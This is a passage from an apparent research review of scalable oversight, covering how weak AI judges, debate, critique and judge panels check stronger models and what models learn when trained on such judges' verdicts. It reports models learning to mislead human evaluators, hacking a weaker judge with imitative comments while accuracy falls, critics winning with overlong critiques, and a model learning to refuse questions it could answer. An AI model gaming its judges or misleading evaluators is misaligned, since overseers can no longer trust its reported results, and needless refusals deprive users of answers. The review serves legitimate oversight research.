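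Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, which had 15 open models assess the same claims. With one type of probe on the models' internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher between families.

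According to the formula, if two models each accept 30% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering each model's false acceptance rate to 25% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 13.0%. An overseer should therefore choose a judge mainly for its accuracy and treat membership in a different model family as a smaller advantage.

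Adding more judges has a similar limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of AI judge.

### Tests that set familiarity against truth

Common misconceptions are useful as wrong answers in tests because they are familiar but false. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, both models in a pair accepted 21% of the false claims from TruthfulQA, compared with an average of 13% across five datasets. However, the rate was almost as high on a test of whether one text follows from another, so familiarity may not be the reason. Namjoo and colleagues showed that the wording of many TruthfulQA answers reveals whether they are correct, so new tests should match right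 and wrong answers in style.

Outdated facts, which the models trained by Davidson and colleagues kept accepting, can serve the same purpose.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject right answers that look unfamiliar. *SLMJury* (2026) examined the errors of three of the best small judges and found that they sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition math problems when the solutions used uncommon notation or an unusual method. Still, about 60% to 65% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Rejections of correct answers could become more common if stronger models solve problems in ways that a weak judge has rarely seen. Gorbett and Jana's method has the same weakness, because unusual wording can make a right answer surprising.

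In 2025, Mahbub and Feng used synonyms and paraphrases to reword answers without changing their meaning, testing whether a judge's preference for its own answers depends on wording. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their swap to the reading questions from that experiment, two of the three judges showed no preference for their own wrong answers, so there was no self-preference for rewording to remove in those two.

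An overseer can also ask a judge about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and the overseer can see this without knowing which one is false. If two judges each accept both statements, they must share an error, because each has accepted the false one.

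Asking a judge about both a claim and its denial catches judges that say "yes" too readily, but it misses consistent errors. A judge that wrongly identifies Sydney as Australia's capital will accept that claim and reject its denial, so its answers won't contradict each other. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove an error in only 2% to 11%.

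To find more of the shared errors, the researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal activity. Given one true and one false claim that both models had accepted, the classifier identified the false one 82% of the time for the kinds of claims it had trained on, and 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets.

To test rejections more strictly, an experimenter could change one step in a correct ten-step solution and count a rejection as correct only if the judge names that step. A judge that rejects the solution for no good reason and picks a step at random will be right a tenth of the time. One that picks the most unusual-looking step may do worse if the false step looks ordinary.

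### Estimating knowledge and familiarity separately

Researchers could also vary truth and familiarity independently. The table shows invented results for one judge.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 90% | 60% |
| **Unfamiliar** | 50% | 20% |

On a test with familiar right answers and unfamiliar wrong ones, this judge would accept 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the right answers were unfamiliar and the wrong ones familiar, it would accept 50% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which is worse than guessing.

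Jacoby's process dissociation procedure suggests a way to analyze such results. Suppose the judge knows the correct verdict with probability *K*. When it doesn't know, it accepts the answer with probability *F*, which depends on how familiar the answer is:

Right answers accepted = *K* + (1 − *K*)*F*

Wrong answers accepted = (1 − *K*)*F*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a *K* of 0.30 for both rows of the table. *F* is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, for familiar answers and 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, for unfamiliar ones. The judge recognizes the correct verdict 30% of the time, and when it doesn't, a familiar answer is three times as likely as an unfamiliar one to get a "yes".

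This version of process dissociation is a proposal. The judge would see right and wrong answers mixed together under the same instructions, so differences in caution between two tests would not distort the results. But the right and wrong answers within each row would have to be equally familiar, which is hard to arrange with real facts.

Invented facts would make this easier. Researchers could train a judge on ten sentences saying that one invented substance cures a disease and ten saying that another does not. Both names would then appear equally often with the disease, so the judge could tell which substance is the cure only by knowing what the sentences said. Like the usual correction for guessing, the equations don't account for partial knowledge, so researchers should report all four acceptance rates alongside *K* and *F*.

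## How a weak judge can be helped to check a stronger model

Suppose a stronger model writes a program that should return the largest number in any list. The program starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. A weak judge may read the code, notice nothing odd and accept it. Then a second model suggests trying the list −3, −1. The judge can trace the program on those two numbers and see that it returns 0, which isn't in the list. The suggestion helps because the judge can check this one list even though it could not tell whether the program works on every list.

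A remark can help a weak judge by giving it a step it can check. Other kinds of help give the judge knowledge, such as a quotation from a text it hasn't read. A reference answer does this too, but it requires someone to already have the answer. Another kind of help is to add the votes of more judges.

### Consultancy, debate and critique

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer. The judge may question it and then decides. Researchers often assign the answer so that the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given on its own.

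In debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers, typically for three rounds, and each can respond to what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the model defending the truth an advantage.

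In critique, a model reads a single candidate answer and points out a flaw, and the judge decides whether the flaw is real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes some artificial tasks where the judge can decide this easily. In one, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. To confirm this, a judge only has to add 5 and 9 and check that nothing carries over from the column to the right.

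The main experiment used summaries of stories and articles, some containing a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. People found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45%, still less than half, when they also saw critiques written by a model. The help did not seem to make them accept bad criticisms, since the summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms people made with help valid, compared with 73% without it.

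Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could write an answer, tell whether an answer was flawed, and state the flaw. Larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, but their ability to state flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect them. A model that detects a flaw but can't explain it can give the judge only another opinion on whether the answer is flawed.

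### When the judge hasn't read the text

The first encouraging results for debate between language models came from reading comprehension tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read the text a question was about, but the judge could not. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, which argued for one answer unopposed, made it less accurate.

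Debate mainly gives the judge information in this setting, because debaters can quote the passages that support their answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. It uses nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges.

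When only the debaters had the article, all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than without help. Those judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On tasks where the debaters had no extra information, such as math and science questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemma 7B worse.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy with assigned answers is a weak competitor, because half the time the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer. Open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, is a more informative comparison. On the tasks without an article, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would be 84% accurate without checking anything. The judges came close to doing this, and were about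 as likely to believe a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer as one that had chosen a right one. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### What a single critic adds

Elasky and colleagues studied critique with judges that could see the whole task. A stronger model wrote an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then read the answer and decided whether it agreed. The model wrote an argument and a rebuttal in each role, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge read the same answer and the arguments in its favor, but nothing from a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

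The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for identifying right answers with the F1 for identifying wrong ones. This corrects much of what is wrong with ordinary F1. In the earlier example, the lenient judge's ordinary F1 was barely higher than that of a judge that accepts every answer, but their macro-F1 scores would be 0.57 and 0.41.

The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

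| Stronger model / judge | Tasks | Solved alone: stronger model / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking: without / with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
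| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The puzzle results are the most relevant to weak-to-strong oversight because Gemini 3 Flash solves only one puzzle in eight, so it was mostly judging puzzles it could not have solved. The critic still helped it considerably.

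Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. For example, suppose half of all answers are right and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the critic lowers the share of wrong answers accepted to 30%, the chance that an accepted answer is right rises from 69% to 75%.

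When judges heard only the case for an answer, they became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The transcripts suggest that the critic helped by giving them something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

In the successful pairings, the critic classified answers more accurately than the judge did alone, and the judge tested the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. Neither condition held in the other pairings. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it mostly stopped checking once a critic was present. Its scores hardly changed, probably because the critic was no more accurate than the judge alone. Since both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show how much each matters.

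A critic can fail the first condition even if it has a large generation-verification gap. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, but in two its judgments were no better than the weaker judge's. An overseer should therefore compare the critic's judgments with the judge's before relying on the critic.

In the successful pairings, the judge with a critic scored within 3 points of macro-F1 of the critic alone. An overseer that could trust the critic could act on its verdict directly, without a judge. A judge is useful because it can reject bad objections, but these critics rarely invented objections, so the experiment hardly tested that ability. The critics' usual mistake was to endorse wrong answers, which is unsurprising when the same model writes the answer and the critique.

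A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Extra rounds may matter more when developers train models to win the exchange. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a rebuttal could make up for a weaker judge during training. They also had to limit the length of critiques, because critics otherwise learned to win almost every time by writing long ones.

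Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The puzzles are also so much harder than the programming problems that the advantage of a better critic is hard to separate from general ability. The result for the larger Qwen models depends on the prompt, and 7.3 points is the more reliable estimate. The researchers also note that training a model on better verdicts may not improve it, and that their results may not extend to tasks such as designing experiments, where no program can check the answer.

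### Larger gaps and facts that are hard to check

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how debate works as the gap between judge and debaters grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess that they took from a public ranking of chatbots. The chance that a player with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

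A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent is expected to win one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues paired judges and debaters of different strengths to find out what determines the result of a debate. On TruthfulQA, better judges were more successful, but the debaters' strength made little difference.

They then used these trends to estimate the chance of success when oversight runs through a chain of trusted models, each checking a slightly stronger one. For debate, with a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success, compared with 50% for a judge that tossed a coin. The estimate extends straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact number means little for current models, but it shows how small the benefit can become.

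The puzzle results are much better, even though Gemini 3 Flash is far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro at solving the puzzles. This is probably because a judge can check an objection to a puzzle answer against the grids. When two debaters disagree about a fact, the transcript may contain nothing the judge can check.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about facts of this kind in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on little-known technologies and scientific developments, such as what policy the United States adopted toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each judge chose between two statements before reading a debate and again afterward.

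With debates to help it judge, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. It had known many of the answers, but the debates led it to abandon them. Debate can therefore do the most harm to the weakest judges.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant did not help them. But they began below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had chosen about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic. Part of the gain may therefore come from people coming to doubt that belief, which would move their accuracy toward 50% even if they could not tell which debater was right.

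### Letting the stronger models decide

If a weak judge cannot settle a dispute between stronger models, the models might settle it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models discuss a question they had answered differently. In each round, both models identified the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five rounds. A weak judge then read the discussion and answered the question.

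The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge reads a discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |
| More accurate of the two stronger models, without a judge | 64.6% |

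Debate appears to help the judges a great deal because it lets them infer that the answer is probably one of two options, one of which is always right. A judge that picked between the two at random would score 50%. The debates gave the judges no usable way to choose between them.

The discussions did better than the debates, but the judge's checking contributed little. When the two models agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. It would also have adopted a wrong answer if both models had settled on one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. An overseer who ignored the discussion and always used the more accurate model's original answer would have done slightly better on average. Discussion passes on the stronger models' knowledge, but it depends on their honesty, which Jiang and colleagues assume.

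The weaker model can also be the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can help without identifying the error. For example, it might only suggest that the answer overlooks a condition, which the strong model can then look for.

Comments from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 60 competition math problems from 71.7% to 75%, a difference of two problems. Comments from a smaller version of Phi-4 raised Phi-4's score from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions, such as rules about format.

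Some of the last gain may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model 16 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of the instruction tasks without comments and 90.8% with them. When they instead reused comments that had previously led it to spoil a correct answer, where they could find any, it still solved 88.0%. On the science questions, similarly misleading comments removed the whole benefit. A fairer comparison would include a strong model that revises its answer without a comment.

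Even when a weak model's comments improve the answer, they don't show whether the overseer should accept it. The strong model still has the knowledge, and it also determines whether a comment is worth following. Jin and colleagues' training method does not solve this problem, because it keeps only comments that lead to a correct revision, which requires knowing the correct answers.

### Combining many weak judges

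Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues enlarged their panels from three AI judges to seven, final accuracy did not improve significantly. They had instructed some judges in each panel to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

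When several judges vote on an answer, the more reliable ones should count for more. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built a system called Weaver that estimates each judge's reliability, mostly without knowing which answers are right. It turns every judge's score into a vote to accept or reject and discards the judges that seem least useful.

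Suppose judge *i* accepts a share *a*ᵢ of right answers and *b*ᵢ of wrong ones. If the judges' errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed factor:

- An acceptance multiplies the odds by *a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ.
- A rejection multiplies them by (1 − *a*ᵢ)/(1 − *b*ᵢ).

Suppose a good judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. When it rejects an answer, the odds that the answer is right fall by a factor of nine. If a poor judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its acceptance doubles those odds. When three such poor judges accept an answer and the good judge rejects it, the odds fall to 8/9 of their original value, so the good judge narrowly outweighs the other three.

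Weaver still has to find these rates. It uses the fact that accurate judges tend to agree, because they are responding to the same truth. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be how much more often judges *i* and *j* both accept an answer than they would if their votes were unrelated, and let *p* be the share of answers that are right. If their errors are independent:

*C*ᵢⱼ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

With three judges that all do better than chance, we can solve for the first one's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones:

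(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² = *C*₁₂*C*₁₃ / [*p*(1 − *p*)*C*₂₃]

Suppose there are one good judge and two poor ones with the rates above, and half of the answers are right. The good judge's excess agreement with each poor judge is then 0.08, and the poor judges' excess agreement with each other is 0.04. The formula gives 0.0064/0.01, or 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, the correct difference between the good judge's rates of 90% and 10%. The good judge's overall acceptance rate then determines each of the two rates. Weaver fits equations of this kind to all pairs of judges at once. It needs correct labels for about 1% of the data, or five to ten questions, to estimate quantities such as *p*.

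Shared errors can defeat the method. If the two poor judges' errors have a correlation of just 0.2, their excess agreement rises from 0.04 to 0.08. All three pairs then agree equally often, so the formula rates all three judges as equally good. With one type of probe, the open models that Gorbett and colleagues studied had even higher correlations on average. Adding judges makes the result depend less on any one pair, but it doesn't help if most of them make the same mistakes.

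In one test of Weaver, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks of math, science and general knowledge, and 33 judges and reward models scored them. The first response was right 68.4% of the time, and the most common answer 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% a perfect judge would have reached. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and the judges were no larger than that, Weaver's choice was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the most common answer.

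Some of the judges in these tests were at least as strong as the model they checked. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored grouping questions by the share of responses that were correct, which an overseer without the answers would have to estimate. Each additional judge helped less than the previous one, which the researchers attribute to shared errors on hard questions. Weaver had trouble finding the correct responses on a set of competition math problems where there were very few.

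## What a model learns from a judge that lacks the answers

A judge can be right about most answers and still do harm once developers act on its verdicts. If they keep the answers it rates highest, or train a model to get high ratings from it, they also favor the wrong answers that it rates highly.

### Picking the best-rated answer

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time. The judge rates right answers above most wrong ones, but 2% of the model's answers are misleading, meaning that they are wrong and the judge rates them above everything else. A developer collects *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. That answer is right if none of the *n* is misleading and at least one is right:

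P(kept answer is right) = 0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no answer is misleading. The second removes the cases in which every answer is an ordinary wrong one. With a single answer, the developer gets a right answer 30% of the time. With eight, this rises to 80%, but with 50 it falls to 36% and with 100 to 13%. If misleading answers were ten times rarer, it would take about 1,000 answers for the rate to fall to 13%.

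A developer can also generate answers until one passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They checked programs with a small set of tests and used a larger hidden set to determine which of the passing programs worked. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program works. For some weaker models, the share of passing programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on its first try, so no number of attempts would have let them match that rate.

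Extra attempts can even lower the quality of the programs that pass. A model needs them mostly on hard problems, where it writes few correct programs, so a larger share of those that pass are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, it was sometimes best not to use the weaker model at all.

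Those checks were tests written by people, but AI judges face a similar problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model changes. It also warns that adding judges can make a majority vote more likely to accept a wrong answer. For example, if each of five judges has a 60% chance of accepting a tempting wrong answer, a majority will accept it 68% of the time, even if they decide independently.

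### Training on a weaker model's labels

Training gives some reason for hope, because a student can turn out better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

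PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student would have scored 80% with correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the most relevant to oversight because developers use such predictions as rewards.

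The hope is that the strong model already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. If a student understands sentiment and most of the labels are correct, it may learn to follow sentiment more easily than to copy the teacher's scattered mistakes. In line with this, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it helped little or did harm on some tasks.

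Students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap in ability between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for simple neural networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the gain.

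The kind of mistake a teacher makes also affects what its student learns. In a mathematical model of training, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out random noise in its teacher's labels but is still limited by what the teacher cannot represent. If a teacher mislabels one question in ten at random, the right pattern is still the easiest one to learn, but if it mislabels every question on one subject, the student learns a simple wrong rule about that subject.

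*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes that having too few labels to reproduce its teacher exactly might also help a student surpass it, even if the student has no more capacity. Goel and colleagues argue that a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% because the two models have learned different things. The theoretical analysis in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise finds larger gains when teacher and student are less similar.

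Burns and colleagues warned that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. Their student models had probably learned little about the mistakes small models make, while future models will have learned a great deal about how people think, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate.

### Approval that rises without accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If some wrong answers score well, training reinforces those too.

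Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training can make a model's answers more convincing to human evaluators with little gain in accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people judge the results under time limits. After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly changed. In one of the story experiments, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after.

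Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the original study's training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the stories, and the trained model saw such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The trained model could therefore learn to argue persuasively but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Although they repeated only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators, the original study is now weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

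Newer experiments with AI judges avoid this flaw. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems, and the model started slightly below that. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the model's accuracy above the judge's, at least for a while. It peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

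After the peak, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising approval and not known when to stop training. Adding a critic to the training raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that level for longer.

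A fluent solution with one mistake can mislead a judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model got each number right but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and a judge almost five times its size accepted the answer.

Wang trained two small models on grade-school math with different judges, in 12 pairings. The table shows the results for the smaller model with three of the judges.

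| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after training | Answers that were right, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Training with an answer key gave the smaller model no clear gain either, so its flat accuracy with the best judge may not be due to the judge. The larger model gained about 5 points from the answer key.

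The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the model exploited it during training. Wang could not establish whether the gap in ability between judge and model also matters, because the only judge smaller than the model it rewarded could solve about as many of the problems as that model.

The wrong answers that training produces can also mislead other judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, using a format that kept it from reasoning when it answered. The model accepted 72% of its own answers before training and 94% afterward, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before training and 92% afterward. Even a panel that required judges from three model families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training,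 up from 44%.

Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself, and this judge could solve about 93% of the problems. The method is of little use to a weak overseer, because a judge that can solve one problem in eight would accept only about one right answer in eight.

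### What carries over to new questions

The judges in these experiments were too lenient. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that strict judges can cause a different kind of harm. The paper reports 814 training runs in which Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were taught to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on others.

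The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader makes no mistakes, a model with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is above one half. The graders included an answer key, five open judges about the same size as the students, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

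Each open judge estimated the probability that an answer was right and accepted the answer if the estimate was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore also used stricter thresholds. To accept only 35% of Llama's answers, the judge had to require a probability of about 0.98. It therefore rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had given a probability of 0.96. In this set, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so even a grader that knew every answer would have to reject at least 58% of the right ones if it accepted only 35% overall.

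The table shows how Llama did on new questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Yue and Vance used the questions about the best-known subjects. The score is the average reward that a perfect grader would give, multiplied by 100. The last column covers a separate test on the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and counts only capitals that Llama knew before training.

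| Grader | Said "I don't know" | Score | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Llama's own majority vote | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |

**The graders' knowledge of individual answers barely helped the trained models on new questions.** Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a rule that needs no training. The rule samples 32 answers to each question from the original model and abstains where they agree least. When it abstained as often as the trained models did, it scored 0.8 points higher than models trained with the answer key and 0.3 points lower than those trained with Sonnet. Training corrected some answers to new questions but turned nearly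 as many correct answers wrong. Models trained with graders that knew the answers corrected about one more answer per hundred questions than models trained only on their own majority vote.

Wrong verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions either. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The students had memorized the wrongly accepted answers one question at a time.

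**Llama did learn to refuse a kind of question whose answers the judge usually rejected.** Llama correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously got right, but only 1% of the present-day ones. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused to name.

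To check whether those few verdicts were responsible, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of its rejections, taken at the threshold where the judge accepts as many answers as the key does. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals in the test when the list accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each condition had only three runs, but the results did not overlap (0% to 13% versus 79% to 100%).

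A student can also learn a sharper distinction than its judge makes. When Llama named a capital correctly, the strict OLMo judge rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. The Llama models trained on its verdicts refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones.

A developer who checks only overall figures could easily miss this. In the test with 12 changed verdicts, Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary new questions when the 12 answers were listed as accepted and to 6% when they were listed as rejected. Average scores against the answer key were 74.1 and 71.4, a small difference for the loss of nearly a whole category. At the same rate of abstention, students trained with strict judges also withheld about as many answers they knew as students trained with random rejections (25.5 and 26.6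 per hundred questions). To find the loss, a developer has to count refusals separately for each kind of question.

Adding judges did not help, because they were uncertain about the same answers. When a majority of five judges accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and its students refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals. A more lenient panel rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train any models with it.

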